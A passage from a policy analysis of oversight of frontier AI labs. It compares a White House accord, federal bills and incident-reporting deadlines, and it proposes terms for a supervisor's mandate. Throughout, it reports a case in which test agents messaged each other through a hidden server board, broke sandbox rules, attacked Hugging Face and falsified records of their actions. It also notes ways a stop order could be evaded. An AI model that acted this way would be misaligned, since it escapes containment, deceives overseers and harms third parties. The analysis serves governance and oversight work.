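3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls and monitoring work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes what they identify.

The accord covers more of a lab's operations than the state laws do, because its first layer includes training. An auditor could therefore question gaps such as the lack of monitors in OpenAI's hacking tests.

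Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The accord imposes no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. National Law Review points out that it sets no qualifications for auditors and doesn't require companies to publish audit results. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour, and that an evaluator might have helped design the controls it reviews. Desai's firm sells accredited assessments and could profit from stricter standards, but the accord's text clearly leaves both possibilities open.

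The companies agreed on deadlines at a meeting with administration officials on 3 December. They are to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and "will aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also promised a timetable for technical controls by the December deadline and minimum internal standards by the January one. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, give it a narrow task, and receive its report long after the next model's release.

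OpenAI and Anthropic may not have to change much under the accord, since both already have board safety committees and agreements with outside evaluators. None of OpenAI's four assessors is checking whether it keeps its own safety commitments, but the accord is worded loosely enough that OpenAI might reasonably claim to have met the third layer.

Starting this way is defensible. National Law Review suggests that a duty to have effective controls and test them independently may stay useful longer than detailed technical rules. The companies also accepted in the accord that putting these steps into law may eventually make sense. Until then, a company that misses a deadline faces mainly embarrassment, though one that publicly claimed an audit it never had could be sued for deceiving customers.

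### Three federal proposals

The proposals for a federal law differ mainly over who should assess a model and how the government could stop it.

| | FRONTIER Act | Hassabis's proposal | Anthropic's draft bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | Private verifiers with a government licence | One industry-funded body | Evaluators without a licence |
| How the government could stop a model | Emergency restrictions, with review afterwards | Testing could become a condition of release | A court order, after proof of imminent catastrophic risk |

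Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes stricter requirements for larger developers. According to amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, large developers would have to publish a safety framework and undergo annual audits of whether they followed it. Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire independent verification organisations. These organisations would judge whether the framework, if staff followed it exactly, would keep catastrophic risk acceptably low, including the risk from staff using a model internally.

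It is better to ask whether a lab's framework is good enough than whether the lab followed it. Silicon Valley Bank's examiners spent much of their effort on procedures while the bank remained exposed to rising interest rates. A lab could likewise pass its annual audit by following every step of a bad framework, whereas a verifier would have to judge the framework itself.

Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the idea of independent verification, argues that competing verifiers can improve their methods faster than legislators can rewrite rules. The government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work failed in practice. This offers some protection against labs choosing lenient verifiers, but revocation would usually come after the failure, and it would be hard to tell a lenient verifier from an unlucky one. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party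 AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) stresses that it is hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

One critic of the bill, amuse on X, fears that a few licensed verifiers with long waiting lists would decide which companies can compete. The bill's sponsors anticipated this and would have Congress's audit agency study the market every year. Another critic, Representative Josh Gottheimer, thinks private audits are not enough and wants mandatory government review of the most advanced models. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, objects that oversight begins too late without records made at the time of each decision. For example, an auditor who arrived at OpenAI in August would have needed the on-call staff's reasons for letting the test continue on 27 June. Requiring staff to write down such reasons would take little effort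 and would help every other kind of supervisor too.

Demis Hassabis, then Google DeepMind's chief executive, proposed a US-led testing body on 14 July. The industry-funded body would test frontier models for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities before release. Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* (2026) explains that Hassabis modelled it partly on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. Testing could be voluntary at first and later become a condition of release in the United States. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly helped develop a similar plan for a body that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

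Industry money could pay for computing power and for experts who would otherwise work at the labs. A single body would prevent companies from choosing their own examiner. Hassabis also argued that it would be more predictable than the emergency restrictions the government had placed on two of Anthropic's models. But the body would depend on the companies it tests, much as Meta's Oversight Board depends on Meta. A fixed levy on all developers would reduce this dependence, because no company could withdraw its share after an unwelcome result. Testing before release also leaves out the stage at which the Hugging Face attack happened, and companies might run more risky tests of their own to prepare for the body's tests.

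Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft bill on 16 October. Under the draft, The Next Web reported, evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said this wording was not precise enough and that the company would rewrite it. Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

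The best argument for Anthropic's approach is that a power to block models is easy to abuse. An administration could use it to punish a company it disliked, and involving a judge would make that harder. Not requiring licences would also avoid the bottleneck that critics of the FRONTIER Act fear. But the government would have to prove an imminent danger using evidence that the lab mostly controls and, like OpenAI in June 2026, may not yet understand.

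The FRONTIER Act's emergency restrictions also require an imminent catastrophic risk, and Fathom wants the government to be able to act earlier. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft differ mainly in who bears the consequences of delay. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government could impose a provisional restriction first and defend it later, so a mistaken order would delay the company. Under Anthropic's draft, the model could stay available while the court considered the evidence, so the public would bear the risk. A short restriction that expires unless a judge renews it would be a reasonable compromise.

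### How soon regulators hear of an incident

Short reporting deadlines do little if the definition of an incident is narrow. OpenAI established on 20 July that its models had probably attacked Hugging Face. If the attack counted as a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU's Code, the first report was due by 25 July. It's less clear whether California's law required any report. Under that law, a loss of control counts as an incident only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer can count without an injury, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Some of the agents had falsified records of their actions, but it's unclear whether that met the standard.

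None of the deadlines would have helped a regulator question the 7 July restart. Staff had seen agents break rules in May and June, but had not seen the kinds of harm that the definitions describe. The deadlines also run only from when the company discovers the incident, determines that it has happened or learns that its model was involved. A company that investigates slowly can therefore delay its report without missing a deadline. The Code is a little stricter because the time starts once the company reasonably suspects that its model caused the harm.

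Regulators could learn of problems earlier if labs had to report near misses, such as a model reaching the internet against the rules. Most of these reports would be unimportant, and 36 evaluators could not investigate them all. Requiring a short notice within a day, and details only on request, would keep the burden manageable. It would also let the regulator ask about a restart before it happened.

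| Deadline for first report | Rule | What triggers it | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | SB 53 (California) | A critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An appropriate authority, such as the police |
| 2 days | EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | AI Office |
| 3 days | RAISE Act (New York), from January 2027 | A safety incident, defined in terms close to California's | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
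| 5 days | EU Code of Practice | A serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights or a model copying itself out | AI Office |
| 10 days | EU Code of Practice | A person's death | AI Office |
| 15 days | EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | AI Office |
| 15 days | SB 53 (California) | Death or injury from loss of control or from tampering with or stealing model weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; or deception of the developer that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk | Office of Emergency Services |
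| No fixed number | White House accord | No duty to report to the government | Board committee only |

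## What the cases share and where they differ

To change an operational decision, a supervisor has to hear of it in time, understand it, have the right to ask about it, be able to alter the outcome, and be willing to do so. The table shows how each supervisory body fared on these five conditions, and its last column gives the first one the body did not meet. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has two rows because it has done much better with releases than with tests.

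| Supervisory body | Told in time | Understands | May ask | Can alter the outcome | Willing | First failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto police board, 2010 | No | Partly | Yes, but members thought not | Partly | Untested | Told in time |
| Silicon Valley Bank's examiners | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Too late | Willing |
| OpenAI's board, 2023 | No, by directors' accounts | Untested | Yes | Yes, but the dismissal didn't hold | Yes | Told in time |
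| SSC, on releases | At least sometimes | Uncertain | Yes | Yes | Yes, at least twice | None known |
| SSC, on the Hugging Face tests | No sign of it | Untested | Yes | Unclear | Untested | Told in time |
| State attorneys general | No sign of it | Little expert help | Yes | Only through a court | Yes | Told in time |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) | No fixed deadline | Uncertain | Partly | Mainly through directors | Unknown | No public test |
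| Embedded evaluators | Likely at Anthropic, less so at OpenAI | Yes | Within their contracts | No | Untested | Can alter the outcome |
| EU AI Office | No sign of it | Small team | Yes, backed by fines | Releases yes, tests unclear | Too early to tell | Told in time |

The table leaves out the three researchers OpenAI dismissed because they were not supervisors. Their case is still relevant to whether supervisors learn of problems in time, since evaluators and committees often depend on employees who are willing to talk.

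Timing failed first in five of the nine rows. This count somewhat exaggerates its importance, because a body that never hears of a decision has no chance to misunderstand it or hesitate to act. Silicon Valley Bank's examiners had the information that other supervisors lacked, and they still hesitated. The SSC might do the same even if it were promptly told of every sandbox escape. The cases are also a skewed sample, since failures attract inquiries and lawsuits, while a supervisor's question that quietly prevents an accident leaves little trace.

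The reasons for bad timing also differ. Toronto's board could have fixed the problem by asking, whereas OpenAI's directors in 2023 distrusted the person they would have had to ask. Other labs have also reported incidents late. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* notes that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese lab Moonshot AI reported similar incidents months after they happened.

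### Why supervisors hear about releases

Supervisors mostly learned about decisions that could not go ahead without them. OpenAI's SSC has had most success with releases, because managers had to satisfy it before launching a model. Staff apparently did not have to satisfy the committee before resuming a hacking test on 7 July 2026, and there is no sign that it knew about the test.

Stronger powers over releases would not close this gap, and neither do OpenAI's written rules. Its Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development only once a model reaches the "Critical" threshold. That framework covers models that staff use internally, but Not For Private Gain (2026) points out that the company's newer Frontier Governance Framework largely covers models released to customers. A breach of the newer document can bring penalties under California's SB 53, so the rules with legal force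 are the narrower ones. The campaign also notes that OpenAI classed its coming Astra model as Critical for cyber abilities before it had updated the Preparedness Framework to say which safeguards that level requires. By 28 August it had restarted its largest training run, and a supervisor questioning the restart would have had no written standard to apply.

Reporting a problem changes little if no one has to act on the report. Examiners had 31 open findings at Silicon Valley Bank when it failed, and METR judged Anthropic's evidence on automated research inadequate when the model was already on sale. OpenAI's new disclosure process has the same weakness. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report* describes a process in which any employee can flag an incident, and OpenAI publishes straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation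 within 12. The public benefits from this, but nothing in the published description requires a team to pause its test until someone has examined the incident.

Dismissal has the opposite problem of being too drastic. No sensible board would replace a chief executive over one restart, and a board that tries and fails may not be able to try again. Three of the four directors who voted to remove Sam Altman left OpenAI's board when he returned. The LTBT's power to replace directors is similarly hard to use over a minor decision, though it may make managers take the trustees' requests more seriously.

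Part-time members without staff have trouble working out what to ask for. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the hacking test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on their message board were among these 198. A director who read only a summary probably would not have known that such tasks existed, while a specialist working for the SSC might have asked beforehand what a very persistent model would do with a task it could not solve.

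### Three notice periods and one restart

The reporting rules that now apply to labs set deadlines of between one and 15 days. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff traced an alert to agents using a server as a message board. If a rule had required OpenAI to report this finding to the SSC, the notice would have been due on 30 June under a 3-day deadline, 2 July under a 5-day deadline and 12 July under a 15-day deadline. Testing resumed on 7 July, so the committee would have had at least seven days before then to ask about the message board under the 3-day deadline, and at least five under the 5-day deadline. Under the 15-day deadline, it might have heard while the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

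The example assumes that staff recognised a reportable event on 27 June, although they let the test continue. The table shows how the deadlines move if staff recognised it earlier or later.

| Staff recognise a reportable event | 3-day notice | 5-day notice | 15-day notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May, when a team sees an agent using the board | 29 May | 31 May | 10 June |
| 27 June, when on-call staff investigate the alert | 30 June | 2 July | 12 July |
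| 4 July, when the server crashes | 7 July | 9 July | 19 July |

If recognition came on 4 July, only the 3-day notice could have arrived by the day of the restart, and it would have left almost no time for questions. Recognition may well have come later, because the server failed late on 4 July and responders opened a security incident on 5 July. Counting from 5 July would move the shortest deadline to 8 July, by which time agents were back on the internet.

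Recognising the event promptly therefore matters more than whether the deadline is three days or five. A week's delay in recognising it would have cancelled the benefit of either deadline, while the longer deadline adds only two days. How the days are counted also matters. 27 June was a Saturday, so a period of six business days would have ended on 7 July, excluding the Independence Day holiday observed on Friday 3 July. OpenAI could therefore have met its present target for its simplest disclosures on the day testing resumed, even if staff had spent no time sorting the case.

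Staff can also recognise a problem but misclassify it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first understood the attack mainly as a security issue and only later as a case of models adopting misaligned strategies for hard tasks. Staff required to report only "misalignment" would therefore not have reported it at first. A duty to report any agent found communicating with agents it was supposed to be isolated from would have covered the sightings in both May and June, whatever staff thought the cause was.

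A written notice sent on 30 June might have helped inside the company even if no committee member had read it. The leaders who handled the server crash could have learned about the message board from it.

### Terms of an effective mandate

These patterns suggest six terms for a supervisor's mandate. Each has drawbacks, and operators could formally comply with each while telling the supervisor almost nothing.

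Automatic notice should depend on events that staff can observe without first agreeing on a diagnosis. Four such events would have mattered in 2026: an agent reaches a system its rules forbid, agents meant to work alone exchange messages, staff run a dangerous test without the usual monitoring, or a team plans to restart work that a security problem stopped. Notice of the missing monitoring could have brought OpenAI's hacking tests to the SSC's attention before anything went wrong. But OpenAI found that one of its models probed its surroundings more and more often during training, so a separate notice for every attempt would make the important ones hard to find. Teams could group similar events and send details on request.

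Operators could get around the notice requirement by assigning an event to a category without a deadline. OpenAI's disclosure process allows extra time for complex cases, especially those involving other companies, so the most serious incidents may take the longest to disclose. Operators could also send a notice on time but leave out the important fact. The California Attorney General's memorandum with OpenAI addresses this well, but only for matters such as a change of control. It requires a notice to include all material facts, and a notice that lacks required information doesn't count as filed. If the same rule covered restarts, a team that left the message board out of its notice could not yet restart.

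Direct access to records and staff lets a supervisor find what the notice omitted, but it takes up engineers' time and increases the risk of leaks. A lab could comply by handing over more records than anyone can read, or a selection that leaves out the awkward ones. The supervisor should therefore be able to draw its own samples and trace them back to the original systems, as the investigators of the Hugging Face attack eventually did.

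Access to staff is easier to obstruct, because employees who are unsure of the rules will keep quiet without being told to. The three dismissed researchers wrote that they had dealt with outsiders "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. OpenAI maintains that they broke clear policies. Its research leaders promised, in a statement published by Financial Express, to remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. An employee would be safer with a written right to answer the supervisor's questions, and would rely less on the employer's forgiveness.

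Operators should answer a challenge with written reasons, which take an hour or two to prepare and create evidence that a court may later demand. Lawyers will be tempted to reduce these to a statement that the team assessed the risk and found it acceptable, which would satisfy the duty but convey no useful information. A better rule would require the team to name the person who decided, the alternative they rejected, what they still don't know, and what finding would change their mind. Under that rule, the on-call staff on 27 June would have had to write down what the agents were telling one another or admit that they had not checked.

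The supervisor also needs the power to temporarily stop tests and training as well as releases. Three days would often be enough to resolve a few questions. OpenAI paused some of its work for two weeks in August and for 11 days in September, so it could handle a three-day delay, though a mistaken stop would still waste expensive computing time. An expiry date would keep a committee from blocking work indefinitely by leaving a question unanswered. An extension should require a vote of the full committee and published reasons.

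A team could evade a stop by launching the same work as a new job. Raj explains that Control Room, OpenAI's system for halting research jobs, stops each job using an ID assigned when a researcher starts it. OpenAI is also developing tools that can halt tests by type of workload, agent or task, and a supervisor's stop should use those broader categories. The team could also wait for the stop to expire. A three-day stop beginning on 7 July would have ended on 10 July, and if nobody had investigated in the meantime, the attack might just have happened a few days later. Starting the three days only when the team has answered the supervisor's questions would remove the incentive to wait.

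California may eventually want its own power to stop AI systems. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order calling for research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents. The state is still far from having that power, and an official who had it would need the same notice as a committee to know when to use it.

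The mandate needs its own staff and budget, because someone has to read the notices, including those that arrive on a holiday weekend. Five specialists at $1 million each would cost about 0.0025% a year of the OpenAI Foundation's stake in the company, which Not For Private Gain puts at close to $200 billion. Finding five suitable people who don't already work for a lab would be much harder than paying them. OpenAI could comply by lending the SSC its own engineers, but they would expect to return to the managers they had questioned. The Foundation should hire at least the senior staff itself and keep its own lawyer, as Morden recommended for Toronto's board. The campaign has asked OpenAI to disclose whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyer.

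The last term is a published record of how the supervisor uses its powers. Publication can help attackers or competitors, and it may lead the supervisor's members to intervene just to look active. A lab could also meet the requirement by publishing only totals. Useful entries would give the date of each notice, the date of the decision it concerned, whether the supervisor asked for reasons or used a stop, and what changed as a result. Sensitive details could follow after a few months.

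The supervisor should write the record itself. Wijk and colleagues changed the structure, emphasis and tone of their report on the Hugging Face attack in response to OpenAI's comments, but stood by their conclusions. Investigators who rely on an invitation can hardly avoid such negotiations. A committee with a permanent mandate could accept factual corrections and refuse other changes.

### Delay and blurred responsibility

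Lab staff have good reason to fear that outsiders would slow urgent technical work and leave nobody clearly responsible for it. In Toronto, handing over the fence took more than 12 hours, and regulators spent over seven months drafting an agreement with Silicon Valley Bank. Both delays happened where several bodies shared a decision.

How much delay a supervisor causes depends on when it intervenes. During an emergency, it should have no say in the technical response. Business Today reported that when a model escaped in September 2026, a person was reviewing the alert within three minutes, faster than any committee could act. Operators should be free to stop anything without asking permission, and OpenAI is working on a system to end tests automatically when paged staff don't respond. The supervisor's staff could receive the same page but not interfere with the response.

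The supervisor should issue its own stop order after the immediate response, when operators propose to continue or restart. The order should never stop monitoring or containment. For instance, if a lab's monitors ran on the model under suspicion, an order to halt all use of that model could also switch off the monitors.

Review before a restart need not cause much delay, because the team has to prepare anyway. The supervisor's staff could read the safety documentation that OpenAI already wants labs to produce before they continue a frontier training run. The staff might have 24 hours from receiving a complete notice to use the temporary stop. If they didn't use it, the team could go ahead. In July, the restart came about two days after OpenAI discovered the break-in on its server, so a 24-hour review during the repairs might not have delayed it.

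Prior review would be harder for routine work. A lab that runs thousands of jobs cannot wait a day before each one, and a supervisor that required this would soon approve requests without reading them. Prior review makes sense only for restarts after a trigger and for a short list of major decisions, such as the first internal use of a new model. For everything else, the supervisor can approve conditions in advance and check a sample of jobs later.

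Reviewing a decision after it is made delays nothing and leaves time to be thorough, but it can improve only later decisions. According to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the state served its subpoena on 29 September. That was 10 weeks after OpenAI disclosed the attack and 12 weeks after the restart. Such an inquiry can still establish who knew what, and its findings can change the conditions that operators must meet in future.

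Keeping responsibility clear is harder than keeping decisions fast. If the SSC received a complete notice and did not respond, managers would be tempted after an accident to call its silence approval. The mandate should state that a named operator makes the decision and answers for it, while the supervisor answers for how it used its own powers. Both may be at fault, and the dated notices and reasons would show how much. The expiry date also helps, because the decision returns to the operator unless the committee openly votes to keep it.

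Supervisors who can be blamed may still behave badly. Some will stop too much work to protect themselves, and others will keep asking for more evidence, as the bank examiners did. A published record would expose either habit, but probably only after a year or two. Excluding outsiders does not make responsibility clear either, since OpenAI has never named the person who approved the restart on 7 July.
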